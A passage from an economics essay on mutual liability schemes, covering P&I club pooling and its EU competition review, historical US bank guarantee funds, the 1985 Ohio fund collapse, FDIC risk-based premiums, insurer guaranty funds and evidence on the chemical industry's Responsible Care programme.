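The claims record covers the owner's whole fleet, which the agreement defines by common ownership, control or management. Newly bought ships are a particular risk because they have no claims history with any club. When an owner adds one to its fleet, the club that already insures the fleet counts as the ship's old club, and the same limits apply. Congress took the same approach to American employers that moved workers into new companies.

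A club that breaks these rules loses most of the pool's protection for that ship for two years. The pool contributes nothing except in the overspill layer, and the joint reinsurance pays only the part of a claim above $150 million. The club would therefore have to pay all of a $150 million claim, instead of the $17.2 million it would pay under the normal rules ($10 million plus its 8% share of the next $90 million). For comparison, West P&I's *Annual Report & Accounts 2026* (2026) reports a free reserve of $377 million. A club could try to buy separate reinsurance, but it would bear the full cost of insuring a ship it had underpriced.

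Another rule guards against owners using a forbidden discount twice. Without it, an owner could leave one club for a second that charged an illegally low premium, then move to a third, which would only have to match that low premium. While the penalty lasts, the first club still counts as one of the ship's current insurers, and the third club must normally match the first club's price instead.

### Passing poor ships' claims to the pool

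These limits apply to ships that change clubs. A club could still gain new business by admitting badly run ships and pass most of the cost of their large accidents to the other clubs. Its $10 million retention discourages this, but the other clubs would pay most of the remaining $90 million of a $100 million claim.

The clubs responded in 1999 by making each club's share of the pool depend partly on its own claims. That share was the average of the club's percentages of all claims, all tonnage and all calls on members.

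Suppose the clubs have $450 million of pooled claims in a year and one club accounts for 8% of each. It pays 8%, or $36 million. One of its ships then has an accident that adds $50 million to the pool. The club now accounts for $86 million of the $500 million, or 17.2% of the claims, and its share becomes:

(17.2% + 8% + 8%) / 3 = 11.1%

It pays about $55.3 million, which is $19.3 million more than before. It bears about 39% of the additional claim, whereas it would have paid only $4 million if the clubs shared costs by tonnage alone. The claims percentage works much like a credibility of one-third in experience rating. (The calculation assumes that the formula counts the current year's claims. If it counted past claims, the club would pay later.)

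The clubs added two further corrections. One adjusted a club's share if it had received more or less from the pool than it had paid in. The other charged the club that brought a claim a 20% penalty on the part between $20 million and $30 million, then the pool's upper limit. The clubs have since raised the limits and may have changed the formula, but a club's record still affects its share. West P&I says its share of other clubs' pooled claims in the year to February 2026 was a comparatively low 7.63% because of its "recent positive Pool performance".

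A few accidents can quickly change a club's position. West brought four claims to the pool in the policy years 2020 and 2021, when pooled claims were about $500 million a year, according to TradeWinds. Its claims and expenses for 2020 were 139% of its premiums, one of the worst results in the group. Four claims are too few to tell whether West had insured worse ships or been unlucky, which is a reason to give claims only a third of the weight.

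Clubs with good records still help pay other clubs' claims. London P&I (2026) reported that its claims and expenses for 2025/26 came to 108% of its premiums, partly because of its share of other clubs' pooled claims from earlier years.

Under the 1999 terms, three-quarters of the clubs could also withhold the pool's benefits from a club whose policy conditions or accounting practices they had not approved. Otherwise, a club could offer unusually generous cover and have the others pay for it.

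### The competition objection

In most industries, an agreement among nearly all suppliers not to undercut one another would be an illegal cartel. The clubs defend their agreement in its opening clauses by arguing that when one member of a mutual pays too little, the others must pay too much, and that their restrictions are the minimum needed to prevent this.

The European Commission examined this defence repeatedly over three decades. It objected to the agreement in 1984, after Greek shipowners complained, and exempted it from the competition rules for ten years in 1985, after the clubs made changes. The main change was the option of a binding contract by 30 September, meant to let owners obtain lower prices. By 1999 owners had used it successfully for only one ship move. The deadline fell five months before renewal, too early for a club to know what reinsurance would cost, and a club that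 misjudged the price could lose access to the pool for two years.

Greek owners complained again in 1995, when the clubs asked for a renewal. This time the objection also concerned the amount of cover. The clubs required all members to share claims of up to about $18 billion, even though many owners wanted less, and any owner could have received a bill for a catastrophe of that size. In 1997 the Commission formally objected to both this requirement and the limits on price. The clubs then accepted several terms:

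- They lowered the common level of cover to about $4.25 billion and left each club free to offer more or less outside the pool.
- They excluded a club's administrative costs from the price limits, so that an efficient club could offer a lower premium.
- They agreed to publish the share of their income that went on administration, so that owners could compare clubs.
- They set conditions under which a club could reinsure an outside insurer, with a right of appeal if the group refused.

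In its 1999 decision the Commission accepted most of the clubs' defence. It had asked London brokers and the clubs' main reinsurers how much reinsurance an insurer could buy with different shares of the world's tonnage. They answered that 30% would be enough for $1.5 billion and 45% for $2 billion, but that anything above $3 billion required more than half. Only one pool could therefore offer cover on this scale, and clubs that could not offer it alone were not restricting competition by offering it together. The reinsurers' answers deserve some caution because they had an interest in keeping the clubs as a customer, but no independent insurer normally offered more than about $500 million, which supports their answers.

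The Commission also agreed that clubs sharing claims need some discipline in how they price cover for those claims. No club would help pay a rival's claims if the rival could use that shared cover to win away its members. This argument doesn't extend to the retention, which each club pays alone and which accounted for 82% of the value of claims. The price limits applied to the retention anyway, and the Commission found that this restricted competition.

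It still exempted the clubs, because it thought a narrower limit would be easy to game. In the earlier example, the owner's risk consists of $400,000 of small claims and $100,000 of pooled ones. If the limit applied only to the pooled claims, a new club could charge the required $100,000 for them and discount the small claims instead, by claiming small accidents were unlikely. A committee would then have to decide whether the club had judged the small claims honestly. Underwriters assess a ship as a whole, partly from impressions of its crew and maintenance, so the committee would face many disputes with no clear answer.

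The exemption ran until February 2009, and the clubs had to report every year on whether they still needed the pool, according to FreightWaves' *EC Publishes P&I Clubs' Exemption Ruling*. The Commission said it would revoke the exemption if the clubs' market share rose above twice the minimum needed for their level of cover. This was a weak safeguard because the Commission had just put that minimum above 50%. Twice that is more than the whole market, so the clubs could not have broken the condition unless the minimum fell.

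A legal reform in 2004 had ended exemptions of this kind, so the clubs could not ask for another. The Commission opened a new investigation in August 2010, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs, and closed it two years later. PYMNTS's *Commission probe into marine insurance comes up empty* (2012) reported that the Commission had worried that the agreements unfairly excluded commercial insurers but found no conclusive evidence. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents more than 80% of the world's merchant fleet, welcomed the outcome and said that the clubs served owners and claimants extremely well (Maritime Professional, *ICS Welcomes EC Halt to P&I Investigations*, 2012).

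The owners' support is some evidence in favor of the agreement, since they pay the premiums that it keeps from falling. But the limits cost the most to owners whose current clubs overcharge them, and most owners could be satisfied while a few are stuck in such clubs. West P&I kept over 99% of its members at its latest renewal, for the second year running. Members might stay because the club serves them well, or because leaving would rarely save them money.

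## Bank and insurer guarantee funds: when the sound pay for the reckless

The shipowners' clubs are few enough to check one another's prices. Pools that protect bank customers have ranged from 13 members to every state bank in Nebraska, so their designs can be compared. Between 1829 and 1917, fourteen American states set up schemes to pay the creditors of failed banks. Indiana's went more than 20 years without a failure. In one of the later schemes, depositors lost about 70% of their insured money.

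### Indiana's thirteen banks

Before the Civil War, most American money consisted of notes that private banks printed and promised to exchange for gold or silver. When a bank failed, its notes lost value in the hands of people who had never dealt with it. New York created the first insurance scheme in 1829. Its designer, the businessman Joshua Forman, took the idea from Canton in China, where merchants with special charters to trade with foreigners were liable for one another's debts, according to the FDIC's *Antecedents of Federal Deposit Insurance*. (The FDIC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is the agency that now insures American bank deposits.)

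New York's version was much milder than Canton's. Each bank paid 0.5% of its capital into a fund every year until it had paid 3%. If failures drained the fund, banks resumed paying, but no more than 0.5% a year. Four banks failed in 1841, and their creditors claimed over $1.7 million, three times the $572,000 available. The state eventually issued nearly $1 million in bonds, and the last creditors waited until 1847 to be paid. *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement, 2010), an article about research by the economist Warren Weber, reports that note holders who needed cash sooner commonly gave up 30 to 50% of the face value.

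Indiana chose a mutual guarantee in 1834. Its State Bank consisted of 13 "branches", which were independent banks with their own shareholders. Each was liable for all the debts of any branch that failed, with no cap. Each appointed a director to the board that supervised the branches. The board received monthly reports, examined every branch at least twice a year, and could restrict a branch's lending and dividends. It could close a branch for mismanagement alone, and the branch could not appeal. New York had only three commissioners for about 90 banks. The law barred them from owning bank shares, so they lost nothing when a bank failed, and they could ask a court to stop a bank only if it was already insolvent or had broken the law.

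Ohio set up a similar system in 1845 with about 34 branches. Four of them failed, and the others redeemed the failed branches' notes in full. Weber attributes the difference between Indiana and Ohio to how much each branch stood to lose if another failed. The failure of an average branch would have cost each of the others about 20% of its capital in Indiana, but only about 5% in Ohio.

To see how this could happen, suppose every bank has capital of 100 and one fails with unpaid debts of 240, of which 165 are notes and the rest deposits. In a system of 13 banks that covers all debts, the 12 survivors pay 20 each. In a system of 34 that covers only notes, as Ohio's did, the 33 survivors pay 5 each.

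The size of a pool, its members' liability and their power to inspect one another depended on each other. A bank would be unlikely to accept unlimited liability for other banks' debts without some control over those banks. Every member can have a seat on the board in a pool of thirteen banks, but this would be unworkable with a thousand. A small membership also makes inspection worth paying for. If inspecting a bank costs 1 and reduces the expected loss to the other members by 60, each of the other 12 banks in a pool of 13 saves 5. In a pool of 601, each of the others saves 0.1, so none would pay for the inspection alone. Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, proposes that these schemes controlled moral hazard to the degree that members had both the incentive and the power to change one another's risk-taking.

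The evidence for this is thin, because it rests largely on one system with 13 members. If Indiana's branches had failed at the same yearly rate as Ohio's, the chance of no failures from 1834 to 1857 would still have been about 14%. The FDIC credits Indiana's success mainly to good supervision, which could be true whether or not Weber's account is. The economist James Hartley disputes that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa succeeded at all. Weber himself found that, outside Indiana, insured banks failed about as often as comparable uninsured ones, or somewhat more often. The guarantee didn't stop panics either, since Indiana's branches, like most American banks, stopped exchanging their notes for coin in May 1837.

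### Flat charges in the farm states

Eight states, most of them agricultural, tried again between 1908 and 1917. They insured deposits instead of notes and charged every member the same percentage, regardless of how it lent its money. Nebraska, for example, collected 0.1% of deposits a year until its fund reached 1.5% of deposits. If failures drained the fund, the state could levy at most another 1% in any year.

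Most of these states limited the interest banks could pay on insured deposits, which made it harder for a reckless bank to attract savers with high rates. Supervision was a weaker check, because examiners often had more banks than they could handle, and the bank commissioner's office in Oklahoma became corrupt after 1919.

Insured banks competed with uninsured ones in the same farming districts, because the US Attorney General had ruled in 1908 that banks with federal charters could not join the guarantee funds. Both kinds of bank faced the same crop prices, which makes them useful to compare. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, argue that insurance removed the discipline that depositors had imposed on banks, and that insured banks drew deposits away from uninsured ones nearby. Insurance lets depositors accept a higher interest rate without asking why one bank pays more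 than another. When crop prices fell after the First World War, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses.

By early 1930 all eight funds had closed. The Texas fund had paid every claim, but it became insolvent after most of its members withdrew. Texas let state banks post bonds as security instead of joining the fund. Vermont had made a related mistake in the nineteenth century, when it paid unauthorised refunds to departing banks and finished with a deficit of $22,000. Neither state charged departing banks anything like the release calls that shipowners must pay when they change clubs.

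| Scheme | Members | Most that a member could owe for others' failures | Who could restrain a risky bank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 1834 | 13 | A share of all the debts, without a cap | A board with a director from each member | No failures |
| Ohio, 1845 | About 34 | A share of the notes | A board with a member from each branch | Four failures, notes redeemed in full |
| New York, 1829 | About 90 at first | 0.5% of its capital a year | Commissioners, through a court | Fund exhausted, state issued bonds |
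| Nebraska, 1909 | All incorporated state banks | 1% of its deposits a year in special charges | State officials | Closed by 1930 |

The table cannot separate the effects of the three features, because no state combined a large membership with unlimited liability and strong peer control. The later schemes also faced a farm depression that might have overwhelmed a better design. The FDIC judges the schemes before 1866 more favorably than Weber does and considers all except Michigan's to have achieved their purposes. It counts New York's as a success, although creditors there waited years for their money.

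### The collapse of the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund

A privately run fund in Ohio showed several of the same weaknesses in 1985. Leaders of the state's savings and loan industry, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing, had founded it in 1957 for institutions too small for federal insurance. By 1985 it had 70 members, and a few had become large.

Each member kept 2% of its insured deposits with the fund and could count this money as an asset. A federal insurance premium was an expense, so the fund looked cheap. Members also avoided the federal ceiling of 5.5% on the interest paid on ordinary savings accounts. According to the *Annual Report 1985* of the Cleveland Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, which helped to manage the crisis, 41 of the 70 members paid more than this and three paid 10%. The fund stated on its emblem that it guaranteed all deposits in full.

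The largest member, Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati, had $672 million of insured deposits, while the whole fund had $130 million. Home State had also lent about $670 million to a single borrower, ESM, a securities dealer in Florida. Government bonds were supposed to secure the loans, but ESM had used the same bonds to secure other loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70 S&Ls Shut by Ohio to Stem Depositor Panic*.

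State examiners had noticed the problem in 1980, when the losses were still small, and recommended strong and immediate action. Kane (1987), in *Who Should Learn What From the Failure and Delayed Bailout of the ODGF?*, describes what followed. State officials negotiated a series of nonbinding agreements with Home State, and its managers broke them with almost no consequences. The fund then collapsed in less than two weeks:

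- On 4 March 1985 ESM closed. Home State faced losses of about $145 million, more than its own capital and the whole fund put together.
- During that week depositors withdrew a net $154 million from Home State, which did not reopen after Friday 8 March. The Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve's Response to the Problems Experienced by ODGF Thrifts* (1985) records that the bank had no financial information on Home State when the trouble began.
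- From 11 March depositors began to run on other members. Daily withdrawals at the seven worst-affected institutions around Cincinnati rose from $6 million on Monday to $60 million on Thursday.
- On 13 March the state authorised a second fund, with about $40 million from a new levy on members and a $50 million state loan.
- On 15 March the governor closed every member. Two in eastern Ohio stayed open at first, but runs began there too and they closed that afternoon.
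- On 20 March a new law let members reopen on condition that they moved to federal insurance. Until then, savers could withdraw up to $750 a month.

The runs spread partly because each member kept an amount equal to 2% of its deposits in the fund. A member with $100 million of deposits had $2 million there. If its net worth was $1.5 million, the fund's collapse left it insolvent by $500,000, even though its borrowers were still repaying their loans. The 68 institutions unconnected with Home State lost about a third of their combined net worth in this way, and at least six became insolvent.

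Kane argues that depositors had good reason to run. The fund had lost its money, about 20 other members were hopelessly insolvent, and neither the public nor the state could quickly tell which ones. Officials had valued members' assets at original cost instead of current market value, so examiners had to reconstruct the balance sheets almost from scratch. Kane thinks the second fund made matters worse by showing how little money the state was willing to put up.

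The other members stood to lose a third of their net worth from Home State, while an Indiana branch stood to lose about 20% of its capital from an average fellow branch. But state employees had inspected Home State in secret, so members lacked the facts they needed to put pressure on it. Kane believes they would have done so if the state had published examiners' ratings and members had reported market values. Ohio also had six uninsured savings institutions, which had to win depositors' trust by themselves. One advertised that it required borrowers to put up 35% of a property's value and never lent for more than 15 years. It gained deposits while state-insured institutions elsewhere were losing them. This one example shows that some savers responded to disclosure, but it doesn't prove that disclosure would have restrained Home State.

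Home State's depositors could not get their money until June. Customers of all but three members could withdraw everything within six months, and most shareholders kept their shares. So savers who had earned up to 10% interest for taking a risk bore little of it. Maryland's private fund failed in May, and the Ohio crisis helped persuade Maryland and three other states to require federal insurance.

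### Charging banks for their risk

Federal insurance stopped the runs in Ohio, but it did not make reckless banks pay more. From 1935 to 1989 the law set one basic rate for all banks, a twelfth of 1% of deposits. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress told the FDIC to study premiums based on risk. The law now defines a risk-based system as one that sets each bank's premium by the chance that the bank will cost the fund money, the likely size of the loss, and the FDIC's need for revenue.

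An early version sorted banks into a nine-cell grid. One side of the grid had three levels of capital, and the other had three groups based on examiners' ratings. Examiners use a scale called CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. The FDIC later calculated rates within the safest category from a formula. An FDIC example from about 2008 includes these items for one bank:

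| Measure | Bank's value | Multiplier | Effect on rate (cents per $100 of deposits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans written off, as % of assets | 0.079 | 0.841 | +0.07 |
| Pre-tax income, as % of risk-weighted assets | 1.951 | −0.420 | −0.82 |
| Weighted average of examiners' ratings | 1.450 | 0.534 | +0.77 |

With the remaining items, the formula came to 2.13 cents per $100 of deposits. A 3-cent increase for all banks raised the rate to 5.13 cents, or $513,000 a year on deposits of $1 billion. If examiners had rated the bank a full point worse, it would have paid about $53,000 more.

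A bank has some control over several of these numbers. For example, it can extend a doubtful loan, which postpones both the write-off and the loss of income. Suppose the bank in the example avoids writing off loans equal to 0.5% of its assets, which would also have reduced its income ratio by half a point. Its premium is then 0.63 cents lower per $100, saving $63,000 a year. The loan losses themselves would be about $5 million, so a bank that hides them is probably more worried about its shareholders and examiners than about its premium. Because the premium changes so little, it also gives the bank only a modest reason to lend more carefully.

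Banks can also game thresholds. Under a grid, a bank just below the line for the top capital group can pay much less by crossing it, even though its risk hardly changes. In 2016 the FDIC abolished these categories for established small banks, so a slightly worse rating or capital ratio now raises the premium slightly, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication. The new formula estimates a bank's chance of failing within three years, whereas the earlier one predicted whether examiners would downgrade it within a year. The new formula still has a threshold, since asset growth raises a bank's premium only above 10%.

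The rule, published as the FDIC's *Assessments*, also sets minimum and maximum rates that depend on examiners' ratings. A bank with flattering ratios but a poor rating can't get the lowest rate, much as the nuclear mutual considers inspectors' ratings when it sets premiums. When the FDIC proposed the formula in 2015, it asked the public whether its measures had "perverse incentive effects", according to the National Law Review's *FDIC Proposes New Premium Assessment System for Small Bank*. It is hard to know how often banks adjust their figures to lower their premiums, because a bank may have honest reasons to extend a loan or slow its growth.

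Large banks have a separate scorecard that includes measures of how concentrated their risks are. Federal regulations (*12 CFR Part 327*) also provide for special charges after a crisis, including one that followed the bank failures of March 2023. A prepaid fund with risk-based prices may therefore still need to collect from the surviving banks.

### Insurers that pay for failed insurers

When an insurer fails, a state guaranty association, also called a guaranty fund, pays the claims that the company can't, up to legal limits. It raises the money mainly by charging the state's other insurers. Like the reactor owners' levy, the charge doesn't depend on how careful each payer was, and the failed insurer pays no part of it. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* uses these associations as the model for shared residual liability, under which other frontier AI firms would pay the damages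 that the firm at fault cannot.

The cost to each surviving insurer depends on which companies the law counts as members of the fund. Elevance Health's *Improving State Guaranty Funds Can Strengthen Consumer Protection* describes changes to state regulators' joint model law for life and health insurers. The changes redistributed contributions between life and health insurers and brought in health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care through their own networks for a fixed fee. Elevance is a health insurer, so it has a stake in who contributes.

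Insurers may also have to pay the levy just after a hurricane that has left them all with claims of their own. *Is the U.S. Insurance Industry Resilient to Climate Change?* identifies features of insurers' capital and of the guaranty system that limit payments to policyholders after extreme catastrophes.

The guarantee may make failures more likely too. It gives policyholders less reason to check an insurer's finances, just as deposit insurance gives savers less reason to check a bank's. Bohn and Hall's *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* points out that this gives a weak insurer a cheap way to borrow. Suppose an insurer has assets of 95 and expected claims of 100. It sells new liability policies for 40, although it expects to pay 50 in claims on them over the next several years. It now has assets of 135, which it can invest in something risky. The owners keep what is left after claims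 if the investment does very well, but the guaranty association and the other insurers cover most of the shortfall if it does badly.

Bohn and Hall studied how fast premiums had grown at property and casualty insurers before they failed. More than a third of the insurers had increased their premiums by over 50% in the two years before failure. Growth was greater in "long-tail" business, such as liability cover, where claims arrive years after the premium, than in "short-tail" business, as one would expect if insurers were using premiums as loans and wanted to hold the money longer. Bohn and Hall also found less of this behaviour where regulators had more resources. But rapid growth can also bankrupt an honest insurer that misjudges its prices, so we can't tell from the one-third figure how many insurers were exploiting the guarantee.

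Comparing insurers before and after a guarantee was introduced better isolates its effect. States passed their guaranty laws between 1969 and 1982, and Mayers, Lee and Smith found in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* that insurers' investments became riskier once a law was in place. The different dates help to rule out a single national cause, such as a year of rising share prices, though an insurer that did business in many states came under several laws at different times.

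The increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which belong to outside shareholders. This weakly supports the view that mutuals, whose members have less to gain from a gamble that endangers their own cover, control moral hazard better. The non-significant result for mutuals could reflect either a small increase or noisy data.

Recent evidence suggests that the guarantees change customers' behaviour less than the theory predicts. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared property and casualty business that state guarantees cover with business they don't. If guarantees made customers careless, sales of covered policies should respond less to an insurer's financial health than sales of uncovered ones. The study found little difference overall, except when insurers were downgraded from an A− rating by the agency AM Best,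 an important threshold for insurers. Growth in their uncovered business then fell relative to growth in their covered business.

Both studies may be right because they measured different things. Mayers and his co-authors looked at what insurers did with their money, while Deng and colleagues looked at whether customers reacted. If most customers largely ignore an insurer's finances even without a guarantee, a guarantee removes little discipline except after a downgrade that they or their brokers notice.

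## Responsible Care: a chemical industry safety programme without penalties

A guarantee fund can bill its members when one of them fails, but members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, paid nothing towards one another's accidents. The programme had no insurance behind it, and its members shared only a reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

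### A reputation in common

When customers and regulators can't tell companies apart, one company's accident costs the others money. Barnett and King give examples from several industries in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more stock market value than the company making the recall. The US government could not work out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup.

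When companies share a reputation, each has much more reason to want the others to be careful than to be careful itself. As with reactor owners, a large company has more reason to take care than a small one, because it gains more from the industry's good name. King and Lenox therefore expected companies such as Du Pont to join Responsible Care even if smaller firms free-rode on their efforts.

Barnett and King later measured how much one company's accident hurt other chemical firms. The damage grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the programme began, so Responsible Care probably protected its members' reputation. That doesn't mean it protected the people living near their plants. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but a chemical company that pollutes may lose only public goodwill, which a trade association can win back with better publicity.

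### What members promised and who checked

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop trace the programme's origin to the mid-1980s and report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version by 2000.

American members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The codes contained over 100 management practices but set no required level of performance. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

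Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the association slowly increased its scrutiny of these reports. At first only a consultant saw individual companies' results, and there was no deadline for putting the codes into practice. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and let one of its committees see the names of companies that were behind. Directors and staff contacted these companies and urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly left the association under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and to circulate the ranking among them.

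The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it said it had never expelled one. A director described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. The association also depended on its members for money, and they could leave at any time.

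In the mid-1990s the association introduced an optional review, in which a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, visited a company. The team checked that the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but didn't judge whether the plan would work. Members also had to make their safety and environmental policies public, and a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this by telephone. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) summarises the results. In 1992 the group called 192 plants with nine questions about their policies. Of these, 58% responded, and 17% of those that responded answered every question. In a repeat test in 1998, 25% were willing and able to give the information.

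### Whether dirtier firms joined

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their sample contained 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register in which plants above a certain size report their emissions of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the inverse of its legal threshold for reporting a spill, so that a pound of arsenic would count for more than a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. The threshold is one pound for arsenic, which gives it a weight of 1, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, which gives it a weight of 1/5,000. A plant that releases 20 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol therefore scores 20 + 1 = 21.

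They then estimated what a plant with the same number of employees in the same line of business would typically emit. If the estimate were 15, the plant in the example would count as dirtier than expected. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

On this measure, dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. Members also tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. Dirty firms have more to gain from membership because they are more likely to be targeted by lawsuits and campaigners, and can point to the programme as evidence of good intentions.

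The programme may not have caused this apparent adverse selection. The association had existed since 1872, and most companies in Responsible Care had joined it before the programme began. In the 1988 to 2001 data in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 89% of members' plants belonged to firms that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty firms to join after 1990, and no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being linked with them.

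### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox found that members cut emissions more slowly than other firms after 1990, when they should have cut them faster if the programme worked. The table shows annual rates of improvement in percentage points, relative to the rate for non-members before the programme and adjusted for differences such as size and past emissions.

| | 1987–1989 | 1990–1996 |
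|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 0 | 10.8 faster |
| Members | 1.9 slower | 0.2 slower |

Before 1990 the two groups improved at about the same rate, and the 1.9-point gap could be due to chance. Non-members then improved faster, while members continued much as before. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, so members were improving too.

However, companies chose whether to belong, and a firm that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to learn from the others. Such a firm would have improved slowly with or without the programme. King and Lenox tried to remove such differences by comparing each firm with itself over time. Firms still did worse on average while they were members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, because only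 they have records both as members and as non-members. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

The emissions data have other weaknesses:

- Members may have reported more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier in 1990 than they were. They would then have had less pollution left to cut.
- The result could depend on the weights for toxicity. King and Lenox's totals had a correlation of only 0.43 with totals based on newer government weights, although their findings held when they tried a third set.
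- They estimated some plants' size from a figure for yearly changes in output that plants filled in unreliably. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with the choice to join in another way, using a technique called instrumental variables. They looked for something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faces strict local rules at a plant in New Jersey, it has to clean up that plant anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. The New Jersey rules don't directly change what Dow emits in Louisiana, so if its Louisiana plant pollutes more or less than similar plants, the difference can reasonably count as an effect of membership. For firms with only one plant, they relied instead on facts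 such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

The method works only if a company's plants don't affect one another. It would make the programme look better than it was if Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana. Statistical checks found no sign that the instruments were invalid, but they can't prove that the instruments are valid.

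The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals more than three years of the average decline.

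The size of this increase is less certain than its direction. In the earlier working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, the main estimate was that pollution per employee increased by about 5%, with a plausible range from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. A simple comparison that did not correct for which firms chose to join put members' pollution more than 20% higher than non-members', so much of the gap came from the kind of firm that joined. Both versions of the study rule out a large reduction. The working paper found that the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee in only about 1% of observations of members' plants.

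It's not clear why joining would make a plant dirtier. Regulators may have inspected members less often, or managers may have felt that membership had earned them some leeway. Either way, the programme would have created moral hazard, much as insurance does.

### Fewer accidents

The strongest evidence for the programme concerns accidents and comes from the same two economists. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100. Even this smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

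The larger estimate needs some caution. The study estimated that the programme reduced accidents involving process safety or breaches of its codes by 5.75 per 100 plants. That is almost twice the estimated reduction in accidents of all kinds, though one would expect the narrower category to show a smaller fall. Li and colleagues also ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The benefit may have been limited to the early years, or non-members may have caught up.

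Still, it makes sense that members would do more about accidents than about emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so a manager who learns a better way to handle a dangerous reaction has good reason to use it. Supporters consider the spread of good practice one of the programme's main benefits, and it needs no penalties when the practice pays for itself. The company bears much less of the harm from routine emissions. Managers may also have put the safety codes ahead of the pollution code because Bhopal was an accident.

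### Outside auditors from 2005

The association was already changing the programme when the early research reached the press. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The old codes had also lost much of their purpose as regulation expanded. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

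Under the new rules, every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm to examine its headquarters and a number of its plants. The first audits took place between 2005 and 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors checked that a company set environmental goals, measured its progress and corrected failures, but they did not require any particular level of emissions.

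In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a government report that said his work with Lenox had played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. He also listed impartial checks among the features of schemes that work. Later studies of the certificates are less encouraging.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, so that a new law or a recession affecting both groups would cancel out. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the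 same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

The auditors may still have improved safety. The association announced the requirement in 2002, and members that prepared early would have improved before the date from which the studies measured the audits' effect. Serious accidents are also rare, which makes a modest reduction hard to detect.

Some studies of ISO 14001, a similar international certificate, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. But companies choose whether to seek that certificate, and those that do may already have been planning to improve. Responsible Care required all its members to be certified, including the reluctant ones.

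### Open entry, hidden performance or missing penalties

Open entry seems to have mattered least. The association had a disproportionate number of dirty firms, but most had joined before the programme existed, so they had not joined to hide behind it. The later studies also tried to correct for the choice to join. Keeping dirty firms out would have improved the members' average without making any plant cleaner.

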